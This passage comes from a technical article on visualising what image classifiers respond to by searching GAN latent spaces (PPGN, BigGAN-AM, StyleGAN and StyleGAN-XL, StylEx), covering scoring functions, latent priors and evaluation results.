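Its derivative is 1 with respect to the target's logit and −1 with respect to the strongest rival's, however high the target's probability is. The same study proposes comparing the target with several of its closest rivals, because comparing it with only one may not account for the others.

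### When the gradient runs out

Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, encountered the vanishing gradient in a classifier that detects singing in short music clips. The classifier takes spectrograms, which show the energy at each pitch over time, and has a single output that a sigmoid function converts to a probability. The probability reached 0 or 1 after very few steps and the search stopped, so the researchers maximised the value before the sigmoid instead. A sigmoid is a two-class softmax with the other class's logit fixed at zero, so the value before the sigmoid is the margin between the two classes, and maximising it is already selective.

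Most other measurements come from model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct private training data. A typical attack searches a GAN's latent space for a face that a face-recognition classifier assigns to a particular person. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) found that, with a log softmax score, the image changes mainly while the target's probability is low. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) plotted that score's gradient during the search and showed that it fell quickly to zero. The target's logit then levelled off, whereas it kept rising under the max-margin score. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of these attacks, attributes the max-margin score's advantage to its constant derivatives.

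Maximising the logit does not always produce the most successful attack. *MIBench* (2024) compared the logit with two other scores, max-margin and one based on the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry that keeps the gradient from vanishing. Attacks using the Poincaré score succeeded most often, at 91.3%, compared with 88.6% for the logit and 81.2% for max-margin. When the attack also used extra classifiers trained to imitate the target classifier, the logit did best, at 94.5%.

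One of these studies, *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind PPGN), gives a reason to prefer the logit besides the size of the gradient. It writes the logit as $S_k = p^{\top} w_k$, where $p$ is the list of features in the classifier's second-to-last layer and $w_k$ holds the final weights for class $k$. Log softmax can improve when $p$ moves away from the other classes' weights, even if $p$ gets no closer to $w_k$. For two of three randomly chosen people, the log softmax search ended far from the features of their real photographs, while the logit search came close for all three.

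The logit has its own shortcut, because making $p$ longer in a suitable direction raises it without limit. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the distance between $p$ and a reference value estimated from public photographs, so their method's success is not evidence for using the logit alone. An attacker also wants a likeness of the training data, while someone studying a classifier may want the features that separate its classes, even if these look little like a typical photograph.

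### The search as a way of drawing samples

Probability theory offers a more principled reason to prefer log softmax. Nguyen and colleagues begin with the joint probability of an image $x$ and a class $y$:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the prior, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's softmax output. If the class is fixed at $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid y = c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y = c \mid x)}{p(y = c)}$$

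The denominator doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y = c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log P_c(x)$$

The second term is the gradient of the log softmax probability, $\log P_c$. The logit $S_c$ does not fit the formula, because it equals $\log P_c + \log \sum_k \exp S_k$. Maximising the logit therefore also favours images that raise the classifier's logits in general, which explains why the hartebeest and impala scores rise together.

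Climbing this gradient alone finds one highly probable image rather than a representative selection. To get a selection, PPGN adapts the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard way of drawing random samples. That algorithm takes a small step uphill, adds Gaussian noise, and accepts or rejects the result by comparing probabilities. Nobody can compute $p(x)$ for photographs, so PPGN accepts every step, an approximation that is accurate only for very small steps.

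PPGN also moves the search from images to codes. Because the generator turns each code $z$ into exactly one image, $p(z, y) = p(z)\,p(y \mid z)$, and the update becomes

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla_z \log p(z_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_z \log P_c(G(z_t)) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The prior term, weighted by $\epsilon_1$, moves the code towards codes that are common for images of any kind. The class term, weighted by $\epsilon_2$, raises the probability of the chosen class. The last term adds random noise with standard deviation $\epsilon_3$, so the search can move from one good image to another.

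The order of these multipliers differs between papers, so copied settings need checking. In the PPGN paper, $\epsilon_1$ multiplies the prior term and $\epsilon_2$ the class term. Nguyen and colleagues swap them in the 2019 survey, so PPGN's final settings of $(10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-17})$ become $(1, 10^{-5}, 10^{-17})$. Mixing up the two orders makes the prior's multiplier 100,000 times the class term's. One caption in the PPGN paper also lists the first two values in the wrong order.

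### How an autoencoder supplies the prior's gradient

The prior term needs the gradient of $\log p(z)$, but there is no formula for $p(z)$ when the codes are features of photographs. PPGN estimates the gradient with a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a code with added noise and learns to return the clean one. If $R(z)$ is its output and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\nabla_z \log p(z) \approx \frac{R(z) - z}{\sigma^2}$$

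The best guess at the clean code lies toward more common codes, so the network's correction points toward higher probability.

For example, suppose that each code is a single number, clean codes follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. The best denoiser multiplies its input by $4/(4+1)$, so it turns 5 into 4. The formula then gives a gradient of −1, while the true value at 5 is $-5/4 = -1.25$. If the noise variance is only 0.01, the denoiser returns about 4.988 and the estimate becomes −1.247. The approximation becomes exact as the noise shrinks to zero, provided that the network has enough capacity and training. The approximation gives the slope of $\log p(z)$ but not the value of $p(z)$, so PPGN still can't carry out the accept-or-reject step.

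### From PPGN-x to the final version

Nguyen and colleagues tried several priors. In their names for the variants, $x$ is the image and $h$ is the code, which is $z$ here.

PPGN-x searches over pixels and has no generator. Its prior is a four-layer denoising autoencoder trained on ImageNet photographs with a noise level of 25.6. Its settings are $(1, 10^5, 25.6)$. The images grew blurry during the search and changed little over hundreds of steps. This suggested that the autoencoder had learned the distribution of photographs poorly and that pixel space was too large to explore quickly.

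The researchers therefore returned to the DGN-AM generator and its fc6 codes. Without a learned prior, at $(0, 1, 10^{-17})$, the images were much better, but a long search kept producing the same one. PPGN-h added a seven-layer denoising autoencoder as a prior on the codes. The autoencoder narrows the 4,096 numbers to 500 and expands them again, and it was trained with noise of about 10% of the average feature value. At $(10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-5})$, the search moved around faster than PPGN-x's, but the images looked much like DGN-AM's. The researchers again blamed the autoencoder, because it had to learn the distribution of codes without any help from images.

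In Joint PPGN-h, the autoencoder passes through an image. The generator $G$ turns the code $z$ into an image, and the encoder $E$, the part of AlexNet that originally supplied the codes, turns the image back into a code, so $R(z) = E(G(z))$. To make this a denoising autoencoder, the researchers retrained the generator with noise on the code, the image and an intermediate layer of features, and added a fourth loss that compares the returned code with the original. The images improved, and the search moved between different ones much faster.

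With four losses and three sources of noise, it was hard to tell what had helped, so the researchers removed parts one at a time. They compared the loss combinations by how well the generator rebuilt photographs, without running a search. The pictures were blurry without the adversarial loss and best with neither the noise nor the loss on the code. This last version, Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, is the final one and uses the settings $(10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-17})$. Its search moves slightly more slowly than Joint PPGN-h's but produces better images.

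The final generator is trained with the same three kinds of loss as DGN-AM's. Nguyen and colleagues say their runs differ from their DGN-AM runs only in the prior term $\epsilon_1(E(G(z)) - z)$, which is strong evidence that this term makes the search move between images. They also varied its weight for the class "planetarium". At zero, the search stayed on one image. At small values it moved from one planetarium to another, and at large values it moved through generic pictures that had little to do with planetariums.

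Even a multiplier of $10^{-5}$ has an effect, because the terms have different natural sizes and their multipliers are not directly comparable. The class gradient also shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1, as in the last row of the two-class table, which gives the prior more influence. This would not happen with a logit, whose gradient has no such built-in decline.

The best version fits the theory least well. The formula for the prior's gradient assumes an autoencoder trained to remove noise, but $E(G(z))$ was not trained to do that. Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator tolerated noise of up to 20% of the average feature value, so the round trip may still pull unusual codes back towards ordinary ones. The search also adds almost no noise. In the standard Langevin algorithm, a gradient multiplier of 1 goes with noise of standard deviation 1.4, while PPGN uses $10^{-17}$,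 which is too small to change a code value near 1 even in 64-bit arithmetic. The procedure is therefore closer to an optimiser with a learned pull towards ordinary codes than to a sampler, and the proportions of different images it produces do not estimate their real probabilities.

### How PPGN's images scored

The PPGN paper compares its images with real photographs and with images from AC-GAN, a GAN from the same year that takes the class as an input.

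| Images | Size in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | Similarity within a class (MS-SSIM) | Sufficiently diverse classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not available | not available | 847 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced in size | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |

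Inception accuracy is the share of images that Google's Inception classifier assigns to the intended class. The Inception score rises when the classifier gives one class a high probability for each image and the images cover many classes. MS-SSIM measures how alike two images are, so a lower value means more variety. The last column counts the classes whose generated images are more varied than those in the least varied class of real photographs.

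The accuracy of 59.6% is the most useful figure for someone studying classifiers, because the search used AlexNet and the accuracy was measured with a different classifier. Images that depended only on AlexNet's peculiarities would probably have scored lower. PPGN's images were far more recognisable than AC-GAN's, though at the same image size fewer of its classes were sufficiently diverse. Real photographs scored much better on every measure.

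The comparison does not include DGN-AM, PPGN's predecessor, so the claim that PPGN's images are more varied rests on looking at the two sets side by side. None of the four measures tests whether an image shows what AlexNet relies on.

### The Gaussian penalty for an ordinary GAN

The codes of an ordinary GAN are simpler to describe than fc6 features, because whoever trains the network chooses their distribution. It is often a standard Gaussian, in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1. Mishra and colleagues used such a GAN, with codes of 128 numbers, for their singing classifier. Their search maximises

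$$a(G(z)) + \lambda \log p(z), \qquad \log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The gradient of $\log p(z)$ is $-z$, so the penalty pulls every code towards zero. Mishra and colleagues would have preferred $\log p(x)$, the log probability of the generated example under the real data, but could not compute it. They argue that $\log p(z)$ can replace it because the two should be "approximately proportional" if the generator is well trained.

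Good training does not make them proportional. If the generator never maps two codes to the same image, the density of its images is

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det\big(J_G(z)^{\top} J_G(z)\big)$$

The last term accounts for how much the generator stretches the latent space around $z$. Where it maps nearby codes to very different images, each of those images is less likely. This effect can be large. Suppose $z$ is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and $G(z)$ is the share of that Gaussian that lies below $z$. The outputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the generator is perfect if the real data are too. All outputs are equally likely, so $\log p(x)$ is constant, but $\log p(z)$ is still highest at $z = 0$, where the output is 0.5.

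Another problem is that a strong penalty pulls the code towards zero, where the generator has had almost no training. The average squared length of a random code equals the number of dimensions, here 128, so its length is usually near $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$, and about 95% of codes have lengths between 9.9 and 12.7. The density is highest at zero, about $6 \times 10^{27}$ times higher than at a typical code, but the region near zero has so little volume that random codes practically never fall there. The generator is therefore trained on almost no short codes. The code at zero is the average of all codes, and its image is likely to look average and lack the particular features of a typical output. A strong penalty also draws searches from different starting codes towards this same image.

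In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) describe this flaw in a method for sharpening low-resolution photographs of faces. They compare the Gaussian to a soap bubble because nearly all its codes lie near the surface of a sphere.

The penalty does no such harm in a true sampler, because the sampler's noise offsets the pull towards zero. The harm comes when a search keeps the pull but leaves out the noise. In a Langevin step with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the pull reduces the squared length of the code by about $\sigma^2 \lVert z \rVert^2$, and the noise adds $128\sigma^2$ on average. The two balance when $\lVert z \rVert^2 = 128$, which is the average squared length of a random code. A sampler over codes doesn't need $\log p(x)$ either, because images generated from codes drawn from $p(z)$ already follow the generator's own distribution.

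The penalty's influence depends on $\lambda$, which was 0.001 in Mishra and colleagues' best configuration. At that value, moving from a typical code to zero would improve the penalty term by only $0.001 \times 64 = 0.064$, while the searches they report raised the classifier's output by between 4.6 and 6.5. The penalty therefore had almost no influence, and the 100 small steps kept the code close to its starting point. At 0.1, the highest value they tried, the same move would have improved the penalty term by 6.4, about as much as the whole gain in the classifier's output.

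The penalty still discourages codes that are too long. To discourage short ones as well, a search can use the log probability of the length itself, which is $127 \log \lVert z \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ up to a constant and is highest at a length of about 11.3. Menon and colleagues instead keep every code on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, by rescaling the code after each step. All codes on the sphere have the same $\log p(z)$, so the penalty is no longer needed and the search changes only the code's direction. The search can still produce an unrealistic image if it finds a rare direction for which the generator works badly.

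The sphere is also appropriate only if the codes are Gaussian. StyleGAN, the face generator in *PULSE*, first converts its Gaussian code into an intermediate one, and many searches use these intermediate codes. *PULSE* applies a transformation intended to make them approximately Gaussian again. *Reconstructing Interpretable Features in Computational Super-Resolution microscopy via Regularized Latent Search* (2024) found that the transformed codes do not follow a standard Gaussian accurately, so holding them at length $\sqrt{d}$ does not reliably keep them in the region where the generator works well.

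## Choosing a GAN and the latent space to search

Limiting the norm of the latent code suits a generator that takes plain Gaussian noise. The same limit may not help with generators that take image features, class labels or codes that another network has already transformed. The choice of generator also determines which pictures the search can reach and how much the classifier can influence the result.

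| Generator | What the search can change | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM's feature inverter | 4,096 CaffeNet features | ImageNet |
| Ordinary GAN | random numbers, often 100 to 512 | usually one kind of picture |
| BigGAN, 256-pixel version | 140 random numbers and a class embedding of 128 numbers | ImageNet, with class labels |
| StyleGAN2 | 512 random numbers, or codes computed from them | usually one subject, such as faces or cars |
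| StyleGAN-XL | 64 random numbers and a class label, or the 512-number code computed from them | ImageNet, with class labels |

The feature inverter's code leaves the search very free to combine numbers in ways that no photograph does. In an ordinary GAN, the numbers have no meaning before training, and almost every random code should give a plausible picture of whatever the GAN was trained to generate. This makes the results more realistic, but a GAN trained only on faces is of little use for studying "school bus".

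### BigGAN and its class label

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which made noise-fed GANs practical for ImageNet. At 128 by 128 pixels, it raised the best Inception score from 52.5 to 166.5, compared with 233 for real photographs. Besides the noise, BigGAN takes a class embedding, a learned list of numbers that specifies which class to draw. Many of the generator's layers scale and shift their feature maps by amounts computed from the embedding and the noise, so the label affects the picture at every scale, from layout to texture.

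Brock and colleagues also trade variety for realism with a simple method they call truncation. They redraw every noise number whose size exceeds a threshold, so the codes are shorter vectors than those used in training. Individual pictures improve, but they converge on one typical picture as the threshold falls towards zero. Some of the larger models produced oversaturated pictures from these shorter codes. Truncation worked for only 16% of the models at first, and for 60% after the researchers added a training penalty that keeps the generator's filters dissimilar. Anyone who lets a search drift towards short codes should therefore check what their generator produces from them.

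The label creates a more serious problem. If the generator receives the label "lawn mower" and the search adjusts only the noise, the picture will contain a mower whatever the classifier has learned. Suppose that three numbers describe a picture: $m$ for the presence of a mower, $g$ for the amount of grass and $r$ for the redness of the mower. The classifier's logit is

$$S_{\text{mower}} = 4m + r$$

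so grass has no effect on it. Given the mower label, the generator always draws $m = 1$ and $g = 1$, and the noise controls only $r$. The search returns a bright red mower on a lawn. The classifier is responsible for the red, while the mower and the lawn both come from the label.

If the search can change the embedding, and the embedding can alter $m$ and $g$ separately, the search raises $m$ but leaves $g$ at its starting value because the derivative with respect to $g$ is zero. The lawn therefore stays if the search starts from the mower embedding, but the mower is on almost bare ground if it starts from the average of all 1,000 embeddings, where $g$ might be 0.2. In a real generator, however, raising $m$ may also change $g$.

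A fixed label is still useful for comparing classifiers. Because the label is the same for every picture, if two classifiers consistently lead to different mowers from the same starting codes, the difference comes from the classifiers. But a fixed label cannot show which features a picture must have for either classifier to classify it as a mower.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, wanted pictures that one classifier assigns to class A and another to class B. They let the search change the label, but only by mixing these two classes. The search vector has 128 noise numbers and two more that a softmax converts into the shares of A and B in the label. They scale noise vectors longer than 11.5 back to that length, which is just above the typical 11.3. The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that needs no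 gradients, and tries 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds.

Sixty people then chose between A and B for the resulting 1,008 pictures. The four classifiers used in the search, all trained to resist small adversarial changes, matched people's choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. Their average had to be near 50%, because the two classifiers in each pair disagree by design, so exactly one matches any given person. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. A classifier and a person can therefore still classify a picture differently even when it comes from a realistic generator.

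### BigGAN-AM: optimising the label itself

BigGAN-AM goes further and makes the class embedding the object of the search. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, developed it to get more varied pictures out of BigGAN, and explaining a classifier was not their aim. With $e$ for the embedding and $c$ for the target class, the method solves

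$$\max_e \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0, I)} \big[ \log P_c(G(z, e)) \big]$$

The search changes only the 128 numbers of the embedding $e$, while the noise $z$ stays random. Because the score is an expectation over $z$, a change to $e$ that raises the score for one noise code counts for little if it lowers the score for the others. The resulting embedding generates many different pictures as $z$ varies, and the search did not have to fix the features that differ between them.

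Each step averages over 20 random codes. The procedure runs for 200 steps and draws a new set of codes every 20 steps, so each search uses 200 different codes. It uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each number in the embedding, and clips those numbers to between −0.59 and 0.61. Li and colleagues ran five searches per class with each of two versions. AM-S searches a small region around the class's original embedding, and AM-L searches a large region around the average of all the embeddings.

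| | Original embedding | AM-S | AM-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | within about 0.1 of the original embedding | near the mean of all 1,000 embeddings |
| Learning rate | none | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| FID | 24.34 | 38.39 | 46.86 |
| Inception accuracy | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| LPIPS | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The figures are averages over the 50 ImageNet classes for which BigGAN's own pictures looked least varied, with AlexNet as the classifier. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the Inception network's features for two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. LPIPS measures how different two images look, so a higher value here means more variety. Real photographs of these classes score 0.90 for accuracy, 0.43 for MS-SSIM and 0.70 for LPIPS.

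Both searches made the pictures somewhat more varied but less realistic, and the large-region search reduced realism more. Li and colleagues estimate that their method closed about half the gap in variety between BigGAN's pictures and real photographs. Based on their rounded averages, it closed about two thirds of the gap by MS-SSIM but only about a fifth by LPIPS. In a survey, 52 people rated the new pictures as more varied than BigGAN's and about equally realistic, but the researchers had first picked the best embedding for each class by hand from 20 candidates.

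Random changes to the embedding did not have the same effect. Small amounts of noise changed almost nothing, and larger amounts cut Inception accuracy to 0.36 and gradually turned daisies into unrecognisable patterns. So the space of embeddings has its own unrealistic regions, and following AlexNet's gradient works better than changing the embedding at random. Still, about 2% of searches ended with an embedding that produced similar pictures for every noise code. Adding a reward for variety made the pictures less realistic.

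The class "window screen" shows how much depends on the class embedding alone. BigGAN had not learned a usable embedding for it and drew the same meaningless pattern for every code. AM-L found an embedding that produced varied, recognisable window screens, and accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The generator could already draw window screens but needed a different embedding to do so. A search that kept the original embedding fixed would have produced meaningless images, and an observer might have blamed the classifier.

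The most informative test for studying classifiers used classes for which BigGAN has no label. Li and colleagues chose 50 random classes from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and ran AM-L from the mean embedding with a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They compared the results with BigGAN's pictures of the ImageNet class that the scene classifier rated closest to each target. Pictures from the optimised embeddings had an FID of 41.25, compared with 53.15 for the closest ImageNet classes. The scene classifier classified 49% of the optimised pictures as the target class, compared with 17% of the ImageNet-class pictures and 57% of real photographs.

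The network that measured the accuracy was apparently the one whose score the search had raised, so the accuracy may be inflated. Two of the five trials behind the FID average have exactly the same FID and Inception score as an unrelated ImageNet result in the paper, which looks like a copying error. The other three trials average 43.2, still well below 53.15, so the improvement does not depend on the doubtful ones.

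For "hotel room", the closest ImageNet class was "quilt", and BigGAN's quilt pictures mostly show beds with blankets. With the optimised embedding and the same noise codes, the generator produced bedrooms with lamps and windows. For "plaza", the closest class was "parking meter", which gave pictures of meters on a street, while the optimised embedding gave squares, buildings and people. Other runs started each search from one of the five closest ImageNet embeddings. They averaged an FID of 42.28 and the same accuracy as before, 0.49, so the starting point made little difference overall.

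BigGAN has no label for hotel rooms, and the noise was the same in both sets of pictures. So the lamps and windows must have come from the embedding, which the search adjusted using the scene classifier's gradient. This makes the pictures better evidence about the classifier than any made with an existing label. They still don't establish whether the classifier responds to the lamps themselves, because BigGAN may have learned to draw lamps in most of its bedrooms.

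### StyleGAN's four spaces

The third way to deal with the label is to remove it. The feature inverter never had one, and neither do most versions of StyleGAN, a family of GANs that usually learn a single subject. StyleGAN puts a mapping network in front of the part that draws the picture, so a search can enter at several points. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, give the sizes for a StyleGAN2 that draws pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

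| Space | What one code contains | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Gaussian noise, the input to the mapping network | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output, which goes to all 18 layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate code of the W kind for each of the 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S, or StyleSpace | a scale factor for each channel of each layer | 9,088 |

Each layer applies its own learned linear function, plus an offset, to its W code to get scale factors that strengthen or weaken the layer's channels. Changing one number in W therefore affects every layer, changing one in W+ affects all the channels of one layer, and changing one in S affects a single channel.

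Wu and colleagues measured how well these spaces separate the features of a face. They generated faces from 500,000 random codes, labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers, and measured how close each number in a code came to controlling only one attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. In a separate comparison with different pictures, W+ scored 0.54 and S 0.63. So if a search in S raises the score of the classifier being studied by changing a few numbers, it is easier to say what changed in the face. These results cover only attributes that the 40 classifiers could label, such as grey hair and lipstick.

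Some later work fits a simple classifier to the style codes instead of using an image classifier. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this with StyleGAN3 faces. For youth and attractiveness, neural networks were about 3% more accurate than the simple classifiers, perhaps because these attributes are not linear in StyleSpace. StyleGAN3 also reconstructed some real faces poorly. Editing a code to cross the simple classifier's boundary is quick, but the edit explains that classifier, which may use different features from a network that takes pixels as input.

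### Freedom against realism

A search in Z can only produce W codes that the mapping network can produce. If $M$ is the mapping network, then $w = M(z)$, and the gradient has to pass through it:

$$\nabla_z S_c = J_M(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_w S_c$$

A search over $w$ skips this factor and steps along $\nabla_w S_c$ directly. The mapping network's outputs, W, fill only part of 512-dimensional space, and nothing keeps $w$ among them, so the search can leave W at its first step. The distribution of W codes has no known formula, so there is no exact penalty to bring $w$ back.

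*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of leaving W: giving different layers different codes, and using codes that the mapping network would not produce. Papers use the name W+ both for the first alone and for the two combined, so a search reported as "in W+" may be much less constrained than it sounds. When Tov and colleagues looked for codes to match existing photographs, codes further from W in either respect matched better but gave less realistic pictures and responded worse to edits. Cars came out with warped bodies, for example. Tov and colleagues do not find this surprising, because StyleGAN was originally trained on codes from W.

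*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) showed how much freedom W+ allows. It searched a StyleGAN trained only on human faces for codes that reproduce given pictures. Searching W gave no reasonable match even for faces, while searching W+ reproduced faces well, and also cats, dogs, paintings and cars. The codes for faces lay about 31 units from the average code, those for cats 71, for cars 83 and for paintings 104. When the researchers removed the nose from a photograph of a face, the generator reproduced the face without a nose.

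This matters for activation maximisation because searching a face generator in W+ only weakly guarantees a face. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers cover it, since face outlines appeared when they blended the codes of two pictures from different non-face classes. Their search had a target picture to copy, and a search guided by a class score may not reach codes so far from the average. But such codes exist, so a large distance from the average code is a simple warning sign.

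*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search for counterfactuals can fail even when the resulting picture looks realistic. A counterfactual is a version of a given picture changed just enough for the classifier to choose another class. Plain gradient steps treat the latent space of StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3 as flat, although the generator stretches it unevenly, so they can produce implausible pictures. Methods that correct for the stretching can still produce a realistic picture that the classifier assigns to the new class but in which a person would not see that class.

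Their remedy measures each step by its effect on a separate vision network trained to resist adversarial changes. If $h_k$ is layer $k$ of that network and $\delta$ a small change to the code, the cost of the change is

$$\sum_k w_k \, \big\lVert J_{h_k}(G(z)) \, J_G(z) \, \delta \big\rVert^2$$

where $w_k$ corrects for the size of the layer. The method starts with a path of codes from the given picture to a real example of the target class, and shortens it under this measure. It then frees the end of the path, adds the classifier's loss, and pulls the end back towards the original picture as long as the class holds. The method did better than earlier ones on three sets of images. Some of that success comes from the robust network and the real example, though, so a convincing result does not show that the classifier under study sees the same features.

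### A penalty towards the centre of W

A cheaper safeguard is to keep the code near the average one. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, used StyleGAN2 to study an image network that they had retrained to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as those of celebrities in the CelebA collection. They maximised

$$F_k(G(w)) - \lambda \lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert^2$$

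where $F_k$ is the average activation of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer and $\hat{w}$ is the centre of W. The search started at $\hat{w}$. The centre of W gives a good average face, so a pull towards it does less harm than a pull towards zero in Z.

The results mostly looked like real people. With a smaller penalty weight $\lambda$, they became caricatures. The caricatures may be more useful than the realistic portraits because they exaggerate the features the channel responds to, which a strong penalty hides.

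Szabó and colleagues also made pictures of the same channels by searching over pixels, without a GAN. These pictures and the StyleGAN2 ones often shared distinctive facial features, which supports the idea that those features come from the channel. But some features that recurred in many StyleGAN2 runs were artefacts, including the person's apparent gender. Repetition across runs was weak evidence that a feature came from the channel, because every run started from the same average face and differed only in StyleGAN2's internal noise.

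A further test reversed the signs of a channel's largest weights, one after another, up to 39 of them. Most reversals changed the face little, and a few changed it considerably. After enough reversals, the search could no longer move away from the average face. An average-looking result can therefore mean that the search found no way to increase the channel's response.

### Linking a classifier to StyleGAN-XL

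For several years, StyleGAN worked badly on collections as varied as ImageNet. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) solved this mainly by changing the training method. It cut Z from 512 numbers to 64, because natural images seem to vary along far fewer than 512 dimensions, and kept W at 512. The class label enters only through the mapping network, so a search over W has no separate label to hold fixed. Each W code still reflects the label that helped produce it.

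A drawback of StyleGAN-XL is that it depends on other classifiers. Its class embeddings start as average features from EfficientNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Its discriminators work on features that two pretrained vision networks extract from the pictures. Training also rewards the generator for pictures that a further classifier assigns to the intended class. In a short test run, this raised the Inception score from 56.7 to 86.2 and hardly changed the FID. The generator therefore already favours pictures that are easy for classifiers to recognise, before it is connected to the classifier under study. If that classifier resembles one of the networks used in training, a high score is even less surprising.

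Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, use StyleGAN-XL without searching for each picture. They generate 5,000 pictures for each of several classes, feed them to the classifier and record $r$, the activations in its second-to-last layer. A linear regression, the linking network, then learns to predict each picture's W code from these activations:

$$\tilde{w} = A r + b$$

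In ResNet-50, $r$ has 2,048 numbers, one per unit. To see what a unit represents, the researchers raise or lower its value within its observed range, compute the new W code and generate the picture. Because the formula is linear, changing unit $j$ by $\delta$ moves the code by $\delta$ times column $j$ of $A$, whatever the starting picture, which makes it feasible to go through all the units. Some units changed one clear feature, such as the size of a mushroom's cap or the length of a dog's legs, and others changed several at once.

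The regression learns which latent codes go with which activations in pictures generated by StyleGAN-XL. If long ears and dark fur usually appear together in those pictures, altering a picture to change the activation of a unit that responds only to ears may also darken the fur. Wehrheim and colleagues therefore fed the altered pictures back to the classifier and recorded how the class probability changed. Many visualisations lack this necessary check. It shows that the combined change affects the classifier, but not how much of the effect comes from the ears and how much from the fur.

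The same link also gives counterfactuals. Starting from the activations of a pug, for example, the method looks for a change $\Delta r$ that maximises

$$S_{\text{target}}(r + \Delta r) - 0.6 \, S_{\text{original}}(r + \Delta r) + 10 \cos\big(\tilde{w}(r), \tilde{w}(r + \Delta r)\big)$$

where the cosine term rewards W codes that point in nearly the same direction. ResNet-50's logits are a linear function of $r$, so the optimiser needs no gradient through the generator, which only draws the results and helps to decide when to stop. Between a pug and a chihuahua, the class probability changed abruptly while the pictures on either side looked almost identical to a person. The method works only with generated pictures so far, and it does not work for vision transformers.

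### Training the generator with the classifier

All these generators can omit features that a classifier responds to. Signs of disease in a photograph of the retina may be tiny, and a GAN can produce convincing images without them. StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style* (2021), trains a StyleGAN2 for the classifier under study instead of using a pretrained one.

An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code, and the generator receives this code together with $C(x)$, the classifier's output for the photograph. It has to produce a picture $x'$ that resembles $x$ and that a discriminator accepts as real. A further loss compares the classifier's outputs for the two pictures:

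$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\big( C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x) \big)$$

This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the classifier gives both pictures the same class probabilities. If the generator leaves out a small lesion that the classifier relies on, the probabilities differ and the loss rises. After training, the method changes one StyleSpace number at a time and keeps those that alter the classifier's logit most.

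To measure the benefit, the researchers also trained a version without the classifier, and counted how often changes to at most ten StyleSpace numbers reversed the classifier's decision:

| Classifier's task | Trained without the classifier | Trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender of a face | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
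| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

An ordinary StyleGAN2 was nearly as good for faces but useless for retinas, because the classifier labeled every image it generated as healthy. A search with such a generator would find nothing, however well the classifier had learned to detect the disease.

StylEx's generator depends on the classifier it is used to explain. During training, it receives the classifier's output for a picture and is rewarded for generating one that the classifier scores the same way, so a success rate of 100% partly confirms that the training worked. The generator may also learn faint patterns that sway this one classifier but mean nothing to a doctor. The discriminator makes this harder but does not rule it out. A pretrained GAN has not been adapted to the classifier, and the same StyleGAN2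 can be used with many classifiers, whereas StylEx needs a new generator for each.

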